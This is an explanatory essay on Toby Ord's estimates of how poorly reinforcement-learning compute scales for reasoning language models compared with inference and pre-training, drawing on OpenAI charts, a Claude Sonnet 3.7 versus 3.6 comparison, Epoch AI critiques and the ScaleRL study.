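# Toby Ord's "How Well Does RL Scale?" and the case for slower gains from reasoning models

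## What Ord claimed, and why it matters where the gains come from

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that language models improve surprisingly little when companies use more computing power for reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. By his estimate, a company has to multiply its RL computing power by 10,000 to get the improvement it would get by letting the finished model do 100 times as much computation on each question. To match an earlier jump, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it would have to multiply its RL computing power by about 1,000,000. Ord read the first figure off charts that OpenAI had published, and reached the second by combining it with other researchers' estimates.

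Ord concluded that growth in computing power, which had driven AI progress for years, would soon contribute less to it. This is a narrower claim than "AI progress will slow down". Ord does expect a slowdown, but in the comments under *How Well Does RL Scale?* on the discussion site LessWrong, he said this was not his main claim. He preferred to let readers judge the other factors for themselves, such as whether AI will speed up its own development or whether funding will collapse.

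Ord is a Senior Researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He founded the charitable-giving society Giving What We Can and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's long-term future. Because he works outside the AI companies, his evidence on scaling is public and consists of launch charts, benchmark scores and other people's datasets.

Ord published the essay on his own site on 20 October 2025 and posted it to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 October, with a summary at the top. A revised preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is dated November 2025, and Oxford's archive records that it was deposited on 12 January 2026. The main estimates are the same, but Ord softened the wording in places. He changed his statement that "we may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to "we may be losing" it. A LessWrong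 commenter had objected to the original sentence, and Ord agreed that it came across more strongly than he intended. He also left more room for further gains, changing his estimate of how much further companies could cheaply scale RL from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10 or 100.

### Two places to spend compute

A company builds a language model in stages. The first, and traditionally the largest, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pre-training compute (the amount of calculation the chips carry out in this stage) grew about 100-fold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ord uses the gain from one such step, a GPT-level jump, as his yardstick.

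In RL, which comes later, the company collects tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests. The model writes out an attempt, the program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. After enough of this training, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it tries an approach, catches an error and tries something else. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first of these "reasoning models".

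Running a trained model to answer customers' questions is called inference. The model has to compute every token it writes, so a chain of thought 30 times as long costs roughly 30 times as much.

Ord calls the two ways of using more compute RL-scaling (more compute on RL during training) and inference-scaling (more compute on each answer). In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, he compared the choice to an employer deciding whether to pay for more years of staff training or give staff more time for each task.

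The two bills behave very differently. Suppose a company spends *T* on training a model, the model then answers *N* questions, and each answer costs *c* to run. The average cost of an answer is

*T*/*N* + *c*.

RL-scaling raises *T*, which hardly matters for a popular model because it is spread over so many answers, but inference-scaling raises *c*, which doesn't fall as customers are added. Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the language-model business had looked a lot like software, with big upfront costs and low costs for each additional customer. A shift towards inference makes the business less like software.

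Ord estimated that RL had raised the total cost of training the first reasoning models by something like 1%, while most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference. AI developers were by then spending more on running their models than on training them, so a 30-fold increase in running costs matters far more than a 1% increase in training costs.

The source of the gains matters because the company pays only once for RL that simply makes a model smarter. If RL mostly makes it worthwhile for the model to reason at greater length, somebody has to pay for the extra reasoning on every question.

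### How to read the charts

Nearly all the evidence comes as charts with a benchmark score on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal steps to the right multiply the compute by the same factor. If one step goes from 1 unit to 10, the next goes from 10 to 100, and the one after that from 100 to 1,000.

A straight line on such a chart therefore looks healthier than it is. It means

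score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

where *b*, the slope, is the number of percentage points that the model gains for each tenfold increase in compute. Steady progress up the chart takes exponentially growing spending. Small differences in slope also turn into enormous differences in cost. With a slope of 20, a gain of 20 points takes 10 times the compute. Halve the slope and the same gain takes 100 times the compute; a gain of 40 points takes 10,000 times, where the steeper line needed 100.

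Ord used OpenAI's o3 model as an example of how people get this wrong. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, the model scored far above o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, and many readers took the gap as a measure of how much better o3 was. But the lower of the two o3 settings used more than 10 times the inference compute of o1's low setting, and the higher one used more than 1,000 times as much. At the higher setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. The chart of these results, made by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had no point at which the two models used the same amount of compute, so nobody could tell from it how much of the gap came from a better model and how much from more compute.

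### Splitting the gain of Claude Sonnet 3.7

To separate the two, you need scores and token counts for both a reasoning model and the model it started from. Ord found one usable pair. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published on 3 October 2025, he compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6), which he took to be its base. He used scores and token counts from the research group Epoch AI.

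Sonnet 3.7 can run with extended thinking off or with thinking budgets of various sizes. Ord plotted its score at each setting against the number of tokens it generated, on a logarithmic axis, and the points fell close to a straight line. He also added a point for Sonnet 3.6, which sat a little below that line.

The rest is subtraction. Write *f*(*t*) for the height of Sonnet 3.7's line at *t* tokens, and suppose Sonnet 3.6 scored *s* using *t*₀ tokens. If the longest chains of thought used *t*₁ tokens, the whole gain is *f*(*t*₁) − *s*, and it splits into two parts:

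- *f*(*t*₀) − *s*, the gain at an equal token count, which Ord calls the RL boost;
- *f*(*t*₁) − *f*(*t*₀), the gain from moving along the line to longer reasoning.

He did this for three benchmarks: MATH level 5 (hard high-school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of a difficult American mathematics exam).

| Benchmark | Gain at equal token count | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
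|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer chains of thought were about 30 times as long as Sonnet 3.6's answers. On GPQA Diamond, where RL did best, most of the gain still required more than 10 times the compute per question.

The 92% is the least certain of these numbers. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true relationship has to be some kind of S-curve, and a straight line is unreliable near either end. Ord acknowledges that fitting a straight line accounts for some of the extreme ratio. He also tried S-curves, and the RL boost stayed well below the gain from longer reasoning in every fit.

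The percentages in the last column (18%, 37% and 8%) are not RL's total contribution, because RL also taught the models to use longer reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 can make good use of a chain of thought 30 times as long because Anthropic trained it to, and there is no reason to expect the same scores from an ordinary chatbot given the same number of tokens. A commenter on LessWrong made this point about xAI's Grok 4, asking whether the version from before RL could match the finished model if xAI ran it for 100 times as long. If not, then RL raises the best performance that longer reasoning can reach, and a comparison of slopes misses the main reason for doing RL.

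Ord replied that he agreed that RL unlocks the longer reasoning, and he thought most of RL's benefit came from this. But he pointed out that a company that has paid for the RL must still pay for the long chains of thought at every use to get the benefit. That seems right. The table is good evidence that the gains of early 2025 came with a running cost, but not that companies could have had them without RL.

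### The estimate that Ord was correcting

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had looked at the same two models and divided the gains differently. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, they concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking had contributed about equally.

They instead measured the improvement by how much extra pre-training compute would have produced it. For a family of models, they fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute used for the non-reasoning model. For Sonnet 3.7 the result was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. To separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, they calculated the same ratio for Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off and treated that as the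 part due to training. It was about half of the total on their logarithmic chart.

Ord objects that Sonnet 3.7 still reasons with "thinking" turned off. It wrote out working in its visible answer, and that working was about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's. Ho and Berg put it at two to three times as long, and listed this among the reasons to distrust their own estimate. Some of the gain they had credited to training therefore came from the extra length.

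Ord's own figures for MATH level 5 allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain may come from longer outputs. Scores rose 28 points over a 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the tokens adds almost 6 points, which is as large as the entire RL boost on that benchmark. So with thinking switched off, about half of Sonnet 3.7's lead over its predecessor may have come from writing more.

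The two splits wouldn't have to agree exactly even after this correction, since Ho and Berg divided up a multiplier on compute and Ord divided up percentage points. But Ord's treatment is better for working out who pays and when, because a token costs the same to produce whether or not the company labels it "thinking".

### One pair of models

Ord explained on LessWrong that he had looked into the matter because two people, who both credited RL with much more than he did, had pushed back on his earlier statements. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, held that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You of Epoch AI held that the growth in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL. Ord thought he had delivered "clear evidence against those takes". The table is some evidence against Hendrycks's claim, since it shows a real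 but modest gain of 4 to 9 points at equal length. It can't settle You's claim about future gains, because it only compares one reasoning model with its predecessor.

It is also only one comparison, of two models that Anthropic released in October 2024 and February 2025. Good pairs are scarce. Ho and Berg passed over the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, partly because it had trained its V3 model in part to imitate an earlier version of its reasoning model R1. V3 is the natural baseline for measuring what reasoning training added to R1, but it already had some of the effects of that training.

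Anthropic also has not confirmed that Sonnet 3.6 was the base of Sonnet 3.7. Ho and Berg found it plausible because Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7, with thinking off, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord writes in his preprint that Sonnet 3.7 was "likely derived" from Sonnet 3.6. RL can't have been the only difference between the two, because Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists data up to November 2024 for Sonnet 3.7, which is after Sonnet 3.6 was released. Ord points out that if Anthropic also improved the base in other ways, some of the gain at equal length came from those improvements and the RL boost is even smaller, which would strengthen his argument.

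Ord could instead have underestimated the boost from RL. His baseline, Sonnet 3.6, was a finished commercial product, not a raw pre-trained model. If Anthropic had already given it some RL on checkable tasks, the baseline includes part of the effect he was trying to measure.

All three benchmarks also consist of questions with definite right answers, the kind of task this sort of RL trains for. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models were barely better than other models at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken, so on those tasks there would be little gain to divide between different sources.

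Ord named the largest gap himself. Sonnet 3.7 shows the effect of going from little or no reasoning training to some, but not what ten times more RL does for a model that already reasons: whether the line moves up, gets steeper, or just extends further to the right. Outsiders can't easily learn this from released models, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to RL. Ord therefore needed curves drawn during training, and OpenAI had published a few.

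## From OpenAI's charts to a million-fold estimate

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam. The left chart plots the score against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the right chart plots it against the compute the finished model used to answer the questions. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100, and in each chart the points lie close to a straight line.

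### The two slopes

On the right chart, 100 times more inference takes the score from about 20% to about 80%. On the left, 100 times more RL takes it from about 33% to about 66%. A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps, so the slopes are

- inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase;
- RL: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

To gain 60 points from RL alone, OpenAI would need 60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.64 tenfold steps, or about 4,300 times as much RL compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, which gives four steps and hence his figure of 10,000. This rounding more than doubles the answer, but he offers it as a rule of thumb, and nobody can read these charts to much better than a factor of two.

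Halving the slope squares the multiplier, so a gain that takes 3 times more inference takes roughly 10 times more RL.

Ord checked whether the inference slope was unusual. He found about the same climb, from 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute, for Sonnet 3.7 on OTIS Mock AIME and for several of OpenAI's models on the first version of ARC-AGI. But he notes that some models level off below 80% or climb at a different rate, often a slower one, and Sonnet 3.7's slope on MATH level 5 was only about 19 points. A shallower inference slope wouldn't matter if the RL slope shrank along with it, but there is no way to check this because Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark except AIME.

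### What o3 and GPT-5 add

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a longer training curve, measured on another version of AIME. The curve covers three orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1 and a fourth for o3, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 62 points, or 15.5 per order of magnitude, and at this rate a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times more RL compute. This is closer to Ord's round number than the estimate from the first chart.

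It is only partly a fresh test, since three of the four orders of magnitude belong to o1 again. Any such curve may also show more than the effect of RL alone, because a model can learn to write longer answers as it trains, and some of the rise then comes from the extra length. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so this may well have happened with o3. If it did, RL adds less than 15.5 points per step when answer length is held fixed.

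Comparing the two models at different token counts avoids this problem. If 10 times more RL is worth about 3.2 (√10) times more inference, then o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it does on OpenAI's chart of score against tokens. I think this is the best evidence for the rule, because OpenAI disclosed the tenfold increase and the comparison separates better reasoning from longer reasoning.

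Ord found the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It appeared on both GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for a model to fix. He says this would fit his rule if GPT-5 had 10 times as much RL as o3. But OpenAI never disclosed how much RL it gave GPT-5, so the comparison can't test the rule. RL scaled far better than the rule implies if GPT-5 had only twice as much as o3, and far worse if it had 100 times as much.

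Changes to the base model or the test settings could also explain some of the saving. A commenter called Peter raised this problem in February 2026 under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay. It also applies to o1 and o3, but less to the original two charts, each of which follows a single model.

Other companies keep their training curves confidential, so there is no comparable data for them. Ord argues that none of them can be scaling RL notably better than OpenAI, since their models are roughly as good. That follows only if they also used about as much compute on RL, because a company with a better method could have reached the same scores with less compute.

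### How much can a few points support?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) calls Ord's reading interesting but objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, that the slopes come from a handful of points, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. It recommends treating the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt".

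The complaint about the axes was already out of date, because Ord's November 2025 preprint reproduces a version of the chart from OpenAI with the relative amounts of compute printed on it. These numbers confirm the factor of 100 that Ord had inferred from an unnumbered chart in the original essay. The absolute amounts are still secret. This doesn't affect the figure of 10,000, since a slope depends only on ratios, but it makes it harder to say how much room for growth is left.

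Relying on a handful of data points is a weakness, because the slope enters the estimate through an exponent, which magnifies any error. If the true RL slope were 18.5 points per tenfold increase instead of 16.5, the 60-point gain would take about 1,750 times more RL. With a slope of 14.5, it would take nearly 14,000 times more. A two-point error in the slope, which is easy to make when reading a chart like this, changes the answer by a factor of two or three in either direction.

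None of this makes RL look as good as inference on the o1 charts, which would require the RL slope to be nearly double what it appears to be. Epoch AI agrees that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL compute. It adds that the returns to inference may be even better than Ord's figures, since he mostly looked at longer reasoning and left out other methods, such as making many attempts and keeping the best. I would trust the direction of the result, but the 10,000 could be anything from about 1,000 to a few tens of thousands.

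### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

So far the comparison is between RL and inference. To express RL in GPT-level jumps, Ord needed a second exchange rate, between inference and pre-training. He took it from two older sources, which he reads as both estimating that 100 times more training is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference. Squaring the 1,000 gives the million:

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL.

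He calls this "an educated guess". The squaring makes it a fragile one, since any error in the 1,000 gets squared too.

In the first source, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He varied how much compute each version used for training and for searching ahead during play, and found that 10 times more training could replace about 15 times more search. If that rate holds for a second tenfold step, 100 times more training replaces 15² = 225 times more search. The RL equivalent is then 225², or about 50,000, a twentieth of Ord's figure.

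AlphaZero learns Hex by playing against itself and getting rewarded for winning, so its training is RL. Jones's result is therefore an exchange rate between RL and inference, and it favours RL. In Hex, 10 times more RL was worth 15 times more inference, compared with about 3 times more on the o1 charts. Hex is very different from language models, and I wouldn't use it to predict how they scale. But if it is too different to be evidence about RL in language models, it is questionable evidence about their pre-training too.

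The second source is a 2023 survey by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, which covers several techniques for trading one kind of compute against the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their table of how far each trade can go. Converted from orders of magnitude into multiples, it looks like this:

| Technique | Training compute, at most | Inference compute, at most |
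|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× |
| Searching ahead, as in board games | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing parts of the network) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Many attempts, when checking is cheap | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Many attempts, when checking is expensive | 10× | 28× |
| Chain of thought | no figure | no figure |

Villalobos and Atkinson declined to give one precise rate. As a rule of thumb, they said a technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for "somewhat more than 1" of the other. Ord's rate of 1.5 orders of inference for each order of training is a fair reading of that, and it is close to the figure in the row for many attempts with expensive checking.

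But most of these trades can't replace the full factor of 100 in training compute that makes up a GPT-level jump. Epoch AI says developers can often combine several techniques to go further, but that differs from scaling one of them. The table also has no figure for chain of thought, the technique that matters most here. Ord's conversion therefore uses "inference" in two senses. On the o1 charts it mostly means longer reasoning, while in the older sources it means tree search, repeated attempts or a bigger model.

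Ord had earlier interpreted the same two sources, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, to mean that 10 times more inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A GPT-level jump would then take 100 to 10,000 times more inference, and the 1,000 figure is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) provides some data on newer models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best ones in each group needed to reach a given score. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. The write-up describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is less than 1.2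 orders and almost the same as in Hex. The gap in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

Here is what each exchange rate implies if Ord's squaring rule is correct:

| Exchange rate | Inference worth 100× training | RL worth 100× training |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ord's earlier range | 100× | 10,000× |
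| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | about 210× | about 43,000× |
| Jones | 225× | about 50,000× |
| Ord's estimate | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| High end of Ord's earlier range | 10,000× | 100,000,000× |

Rounding the slopes matters here too. With 16.5 points instead of 15, Ord's estimate falls from a million to about 285,000, and the figure from Jones becomes about 19,000. The two measured ratios in the table are both well below a million, and I think tens of thousands is a better central guess than Ord's. That is still hundreds of times the factor of 100 that pre-training needed.

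### How to divide a budget

Ord doesn't think companies should stop scaling RL, even though it yields so little for the compute it uses. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a question-and-answer page on the Effective Altruism Forum, he suggested that a company might divide its compute between pre-training, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. He didn't show the calculation, but the ratio follows directly from his exchange rates.

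Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of each kind of compute, and the contributions simply add up:

capability = *p* log *P* + *r* log *R* + *i* log *I*,

where *P*, *R* and *I* are the amounts spent on pre-training, RL and inference, and *p*, *r* and *i* measure how much each tenfold increase helps. One more unit of pre-training adds an amount proportional to *p*/*P*, and likewise for the others. At the best split these must all be equal, since otherwise the company could gain by moving a unit from one to another. So the company should spend on each in proportion to *p*, *r* and *i*.

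By Ord's figures, the same gain takes 2 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, 6 more of RL compute or 3 more of inference compute. The gain per order of magnitude is inversely proportional to these numbers, so the ratio for pre-training, RL and inference is 3:1:2. Epoch AI had derived the same rule for training and inference compute.

This split is much less sensitive to the choice of ratio than the million-fold estimate is. Using Jones's ratio instead of Ord's cuts the RL equivalent of a GPT-level jump by a factor of 20, but the split only moves to about 2.4:1:2, because it depends on the number of zeros in that figure rather than the figure itself. RL's share rises from 17% to 19%. According to Tremlett and Ord's thread, however, Ord expects pre-training's 3 to shrink as companies run out of high-quality text.

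The formula assumes that each kind of compute helps by the same amount whatever the company spends on the others. This is doubtful for RL and inference, since RL teaches a model to use a long chain of thought.

### Tasks that no amount of thinking would reach

The LessWrong objection about Grok 4 rests on the same dependence. Ord measured both slopes where scores are still climbing, below the level at which longer reasoning stops helping, and more RL can raise that level.

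An exchange rate between RL and extra tokens can't capture a rise in the highest score a model can reach. For example, an earlier model might level off at 60% however long it thinks, while a later model with 10 times more RL levels off at 80%. To keep up with the later model at a score of 50%, the earlier model may well need 3 times as many tokens. No number of tokens will get it to 70%, so a company that wants that score has to do the RL, whatever the slopes are.

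Real models probably behave this way. Epoch AI accepts that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, such as many of the tasks METR uses to test how long a piece of work AI agents can complete. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Those figures are for training as a whole, so they can't show how much of the higher ceiling came from RL.

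Epoch AI also supports Ord's reply about running costs, because harder tasks often take more steps and RL doesn't seem to pack many more steps into a single forward pass (the run through the network that produces each token). A model that has learned to do a longer task therefore has to write more tokens to do it. The LessWrong commenter largely accepted this too, but expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last one, by making still longer reasoning worthwhile. The commenter also thought customers would pay for the results.

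I think Ord is right about who pays, but his answer doesn't resolve the objection to his numbers. The 10,000-fold figure is the increase in RL compute needed to reach scores that the earlier model could also have reached by thinking longer. A new ability could take more compute or less. The objection applies more strongly to the million-fold estimate, because a GPT-level jump consists largely of new abilities. Much of what made GPT-4 impressive was work that GPT-3 couldn't have done however many tokens it wrote.

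## Why RL might scale poorly, and whether better methods change that

Ord had suggested a reason for RL's poor returns a month before the main essay, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He argued that RL gives a model very little information to learn from relative to the compute it uses.

### One bit at the end of a long attempt

In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, and how much it learns depends on how surprising the correct token is. GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits of information. That falls to about 11 bits if the model already knows how common each token is, and to only a few if it can also use the context. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

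In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model writes thousands of tokens and then finds out only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and to 0.08 at 99%, because the result is nearly always the same. Ord notes that this could be a problem for companies that want to train a model to be reliable at tasks it can already do.

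He took 10,000 tokens as a typical length for an attempt in the o1 era, since DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 on AIME problems. For METR's longer tasks, he guessed a million. The ratio of pre-training's information per token to RL's is then

- 3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 for the shorter attempts;
- 3 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 3,000,000 for the longer ones.

Ord's own summary is more cautious, with a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

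These are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Ord also points out that a company could give partial credit, which would deliver more than 1 bit per attempt, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether code works is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

That last caveat weakens the argument a lot, because counting bits doesn't measure how much ability they add. A reader of Ord's LessWrong post observed that, by this count, perhaps a millionth of the information in o3 came from RL, yet o3 was clearly far more than a millionth better than GPT-4o.

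### Depth without breadth

Ord argues that RL has succeeded despite all this because it makes a model very good at the tasks it practises, while doing little for its other abilities. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made them worse at another. Pre-training, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted. Ord therefore expects RL to produce fewer of the surprise abilities that people kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

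*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of Ord's hypothesis. Two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, were trained on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every other task. These results fit the hypothesis fairly well, although the maths training did have erratic effects on other tasks, and companies train on a much wider mix of tasks.

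Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth gains on tasks that its model had not seen in training. But unseen tasks can be very similar to the training tasks, so this is weak evidence that the gains extend to a broad range of tasks.

### A shift is not a slope

In the main essay, Ord wrote that the poor scaling of RL "fits with" its information inefficiency. A commenter on LessWrong, whom Ord addressed as Jacob, found a gap in this. Suppose RL needs *k* times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount. Then

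score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*C*/*k*) = (*a* − *b* log₁₀ *k*) + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

where *C* is compute. The inefficiency moves the line without changing its slope, *b*. If *k* is 10,000, RL starts four tenfold steps behind and then improves just as fast as pre-training. But Ord's evidence from the o1 charts was about the slope. To explain that, the information RL provides per unit of compute has to fall as training goes on, and fall faster than it does in pre-training.

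Jacob saw a few ways RL might scale poorly. Pass-or-fail results become less informative as a model approaches a perfect score, although pre-training has a similar problem as text becomes more predictable to the model. The model can also overfit to its training tasks, so that less of what it learns helps on the benchmark. Harder tasks need longer attempts, but each attempt still gives only a single pass-or-fail bit.

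Ord agreed that his explanation wasn't "quite the right shape" and tried to repair it using the length of the attempts. In DeepSeek's training of R1, the average response grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 rounds. If the cost of a round grows in step with its number, so that round *n* costs *cn*, then *N* rounds cost

*C* = *c*(1 + 2 + … + *N*) ≈ *cN*²/2.

A company that spends 100 times as much compute therefore gets only 10 times as many rounds. If the score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in rounds, then

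score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N* = constant + (*b*/2) log₁₀ *C*,

and the slope against compute is half of what it would be if attempts stayed the same length. Jacob gave the general rule: if length grows as *n* to the power *m*, the slope falls by a factor of *m* + 1.

Halving the slope accounts for much of Ord's million-fold estimate. It raises the 100-fold increase in compute behind a GPT-level jump to 10,000-fold. The remaining factor of 100 comes from his exchange rate between inference and pre-training.

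The repair also counts longer attempts only as extra compute, but longer chains of thought raise scores too, which offsets some of that compute. Ord was tentative about the derivation and said it rested on "a couple of biggish assumptions". His November preprint still has the original sentence about information inefficiency, without the repair.

### Jacob's smaller penalty

Jacob thought the effect was real but that Ord had overstated it. Ord's figures imply that RL needs 3 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training for the same gain. Jacob guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, which would mean a GPT-level jump takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute.

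His reason was that RL started from such a small base that companies found it cheaper to add compute than to build new tasks to train on. As RL compute gets expensive, they will spend more on tasks as well, which should reduce overfitting and bring the slope closer to pre-training's.

Some evidence suggests that compute alone runs into diminishing returns. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to study how best to divide RL compute between more attempts at each problem, more problems at a time and more rounds of training. The best number of attempts per problem rose with total compute, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments, 512 remained the best choice even when they tried as many as 2,048. They argue that this is to be expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed.

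But new problems may matter less than Jacob supposed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) found that when problems were scarce, results depended mainly on the total amount of training, not on the number of different problems. If so, a company could get quite far by reusing old ones. The tests covered only maths, though, and a few thousand problems may represent maths better than they would software engineering.

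### What ScaleRL measured

The largest public study of RL methods is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 maths problems. They kept back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured how many the model could solve. After testing changes to the training method one at a time, they combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours.

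They described each run with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the initial success rate and *A* is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited RL compute. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent *B* sets how steeply the success rate climbs.

Calculating the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. A different loss function (the formula that turns successes and failures into changes to the model) also raised it substantially, and so did bigger batches of problems. A larger model reached a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

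Other choices mainly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling. For example, Khatri and colleagues saved a lot of time by generating new attempts on some chips while others were still training on the old ones, but the ceiling stayed about the same. When they reversed one choice at a time from the full ScaleRL recipe, most of the differences were also in speed. The improvements overlap, so a company can't add up their separate effects on the ceiling.

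The exponent *B* for ScaleRL was about 2, so a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with only about 9 times more compute (81^(1/*B*)). OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A sigmoid from 0% to 100% through those two endpoints would have an exponent of about 0.33. By this rough comparison, OpenAI's curve was far shallower than ScaleRL's but kept rising over a much wider range of compute.

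One plausible reason is that the sigmoid describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI could change its tasks, methods and length limits between o1 and o3. A long straight line might be several short S-curves joined together. If so, extending the line requires a steady supply of new tasks and methods, and Ord's slope measures the success of OpenAI's whole research programme as much as the return on compute.

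An obvious remedy for the halved slope is to stop attempts from getting longer, which saves compute early on but lowers final performance. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on attempt length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 in their ScaleRL study, the model learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling.

Meta took a middle course with Muse Spark by penalising long thinking during RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as it improved further. So attempts don't have to get longer in step with training, although the derivation assumed they do.

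### How much a better method could change

Epoch AI used the ScaleRL results to question Ord's 10,000-fold figure. On comparable tests, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI similarly doubled its slope on the o1 chart, from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point gain would take about 66 times more compute instead of 4,300. RL would then scale slightly better than inference did on that chart.

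Epoch AI acknowledges that these experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's. It is also unclear which recipe o1's training resembled. If OpenAI was using something as good as ScaleRL in 2024, Ord's slope already includes this improvement. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably had little reason to optimise its RL then, because RL was a small part of the total training cost. It expects companies have made considerable progress since, largely through better and more varied tasks.

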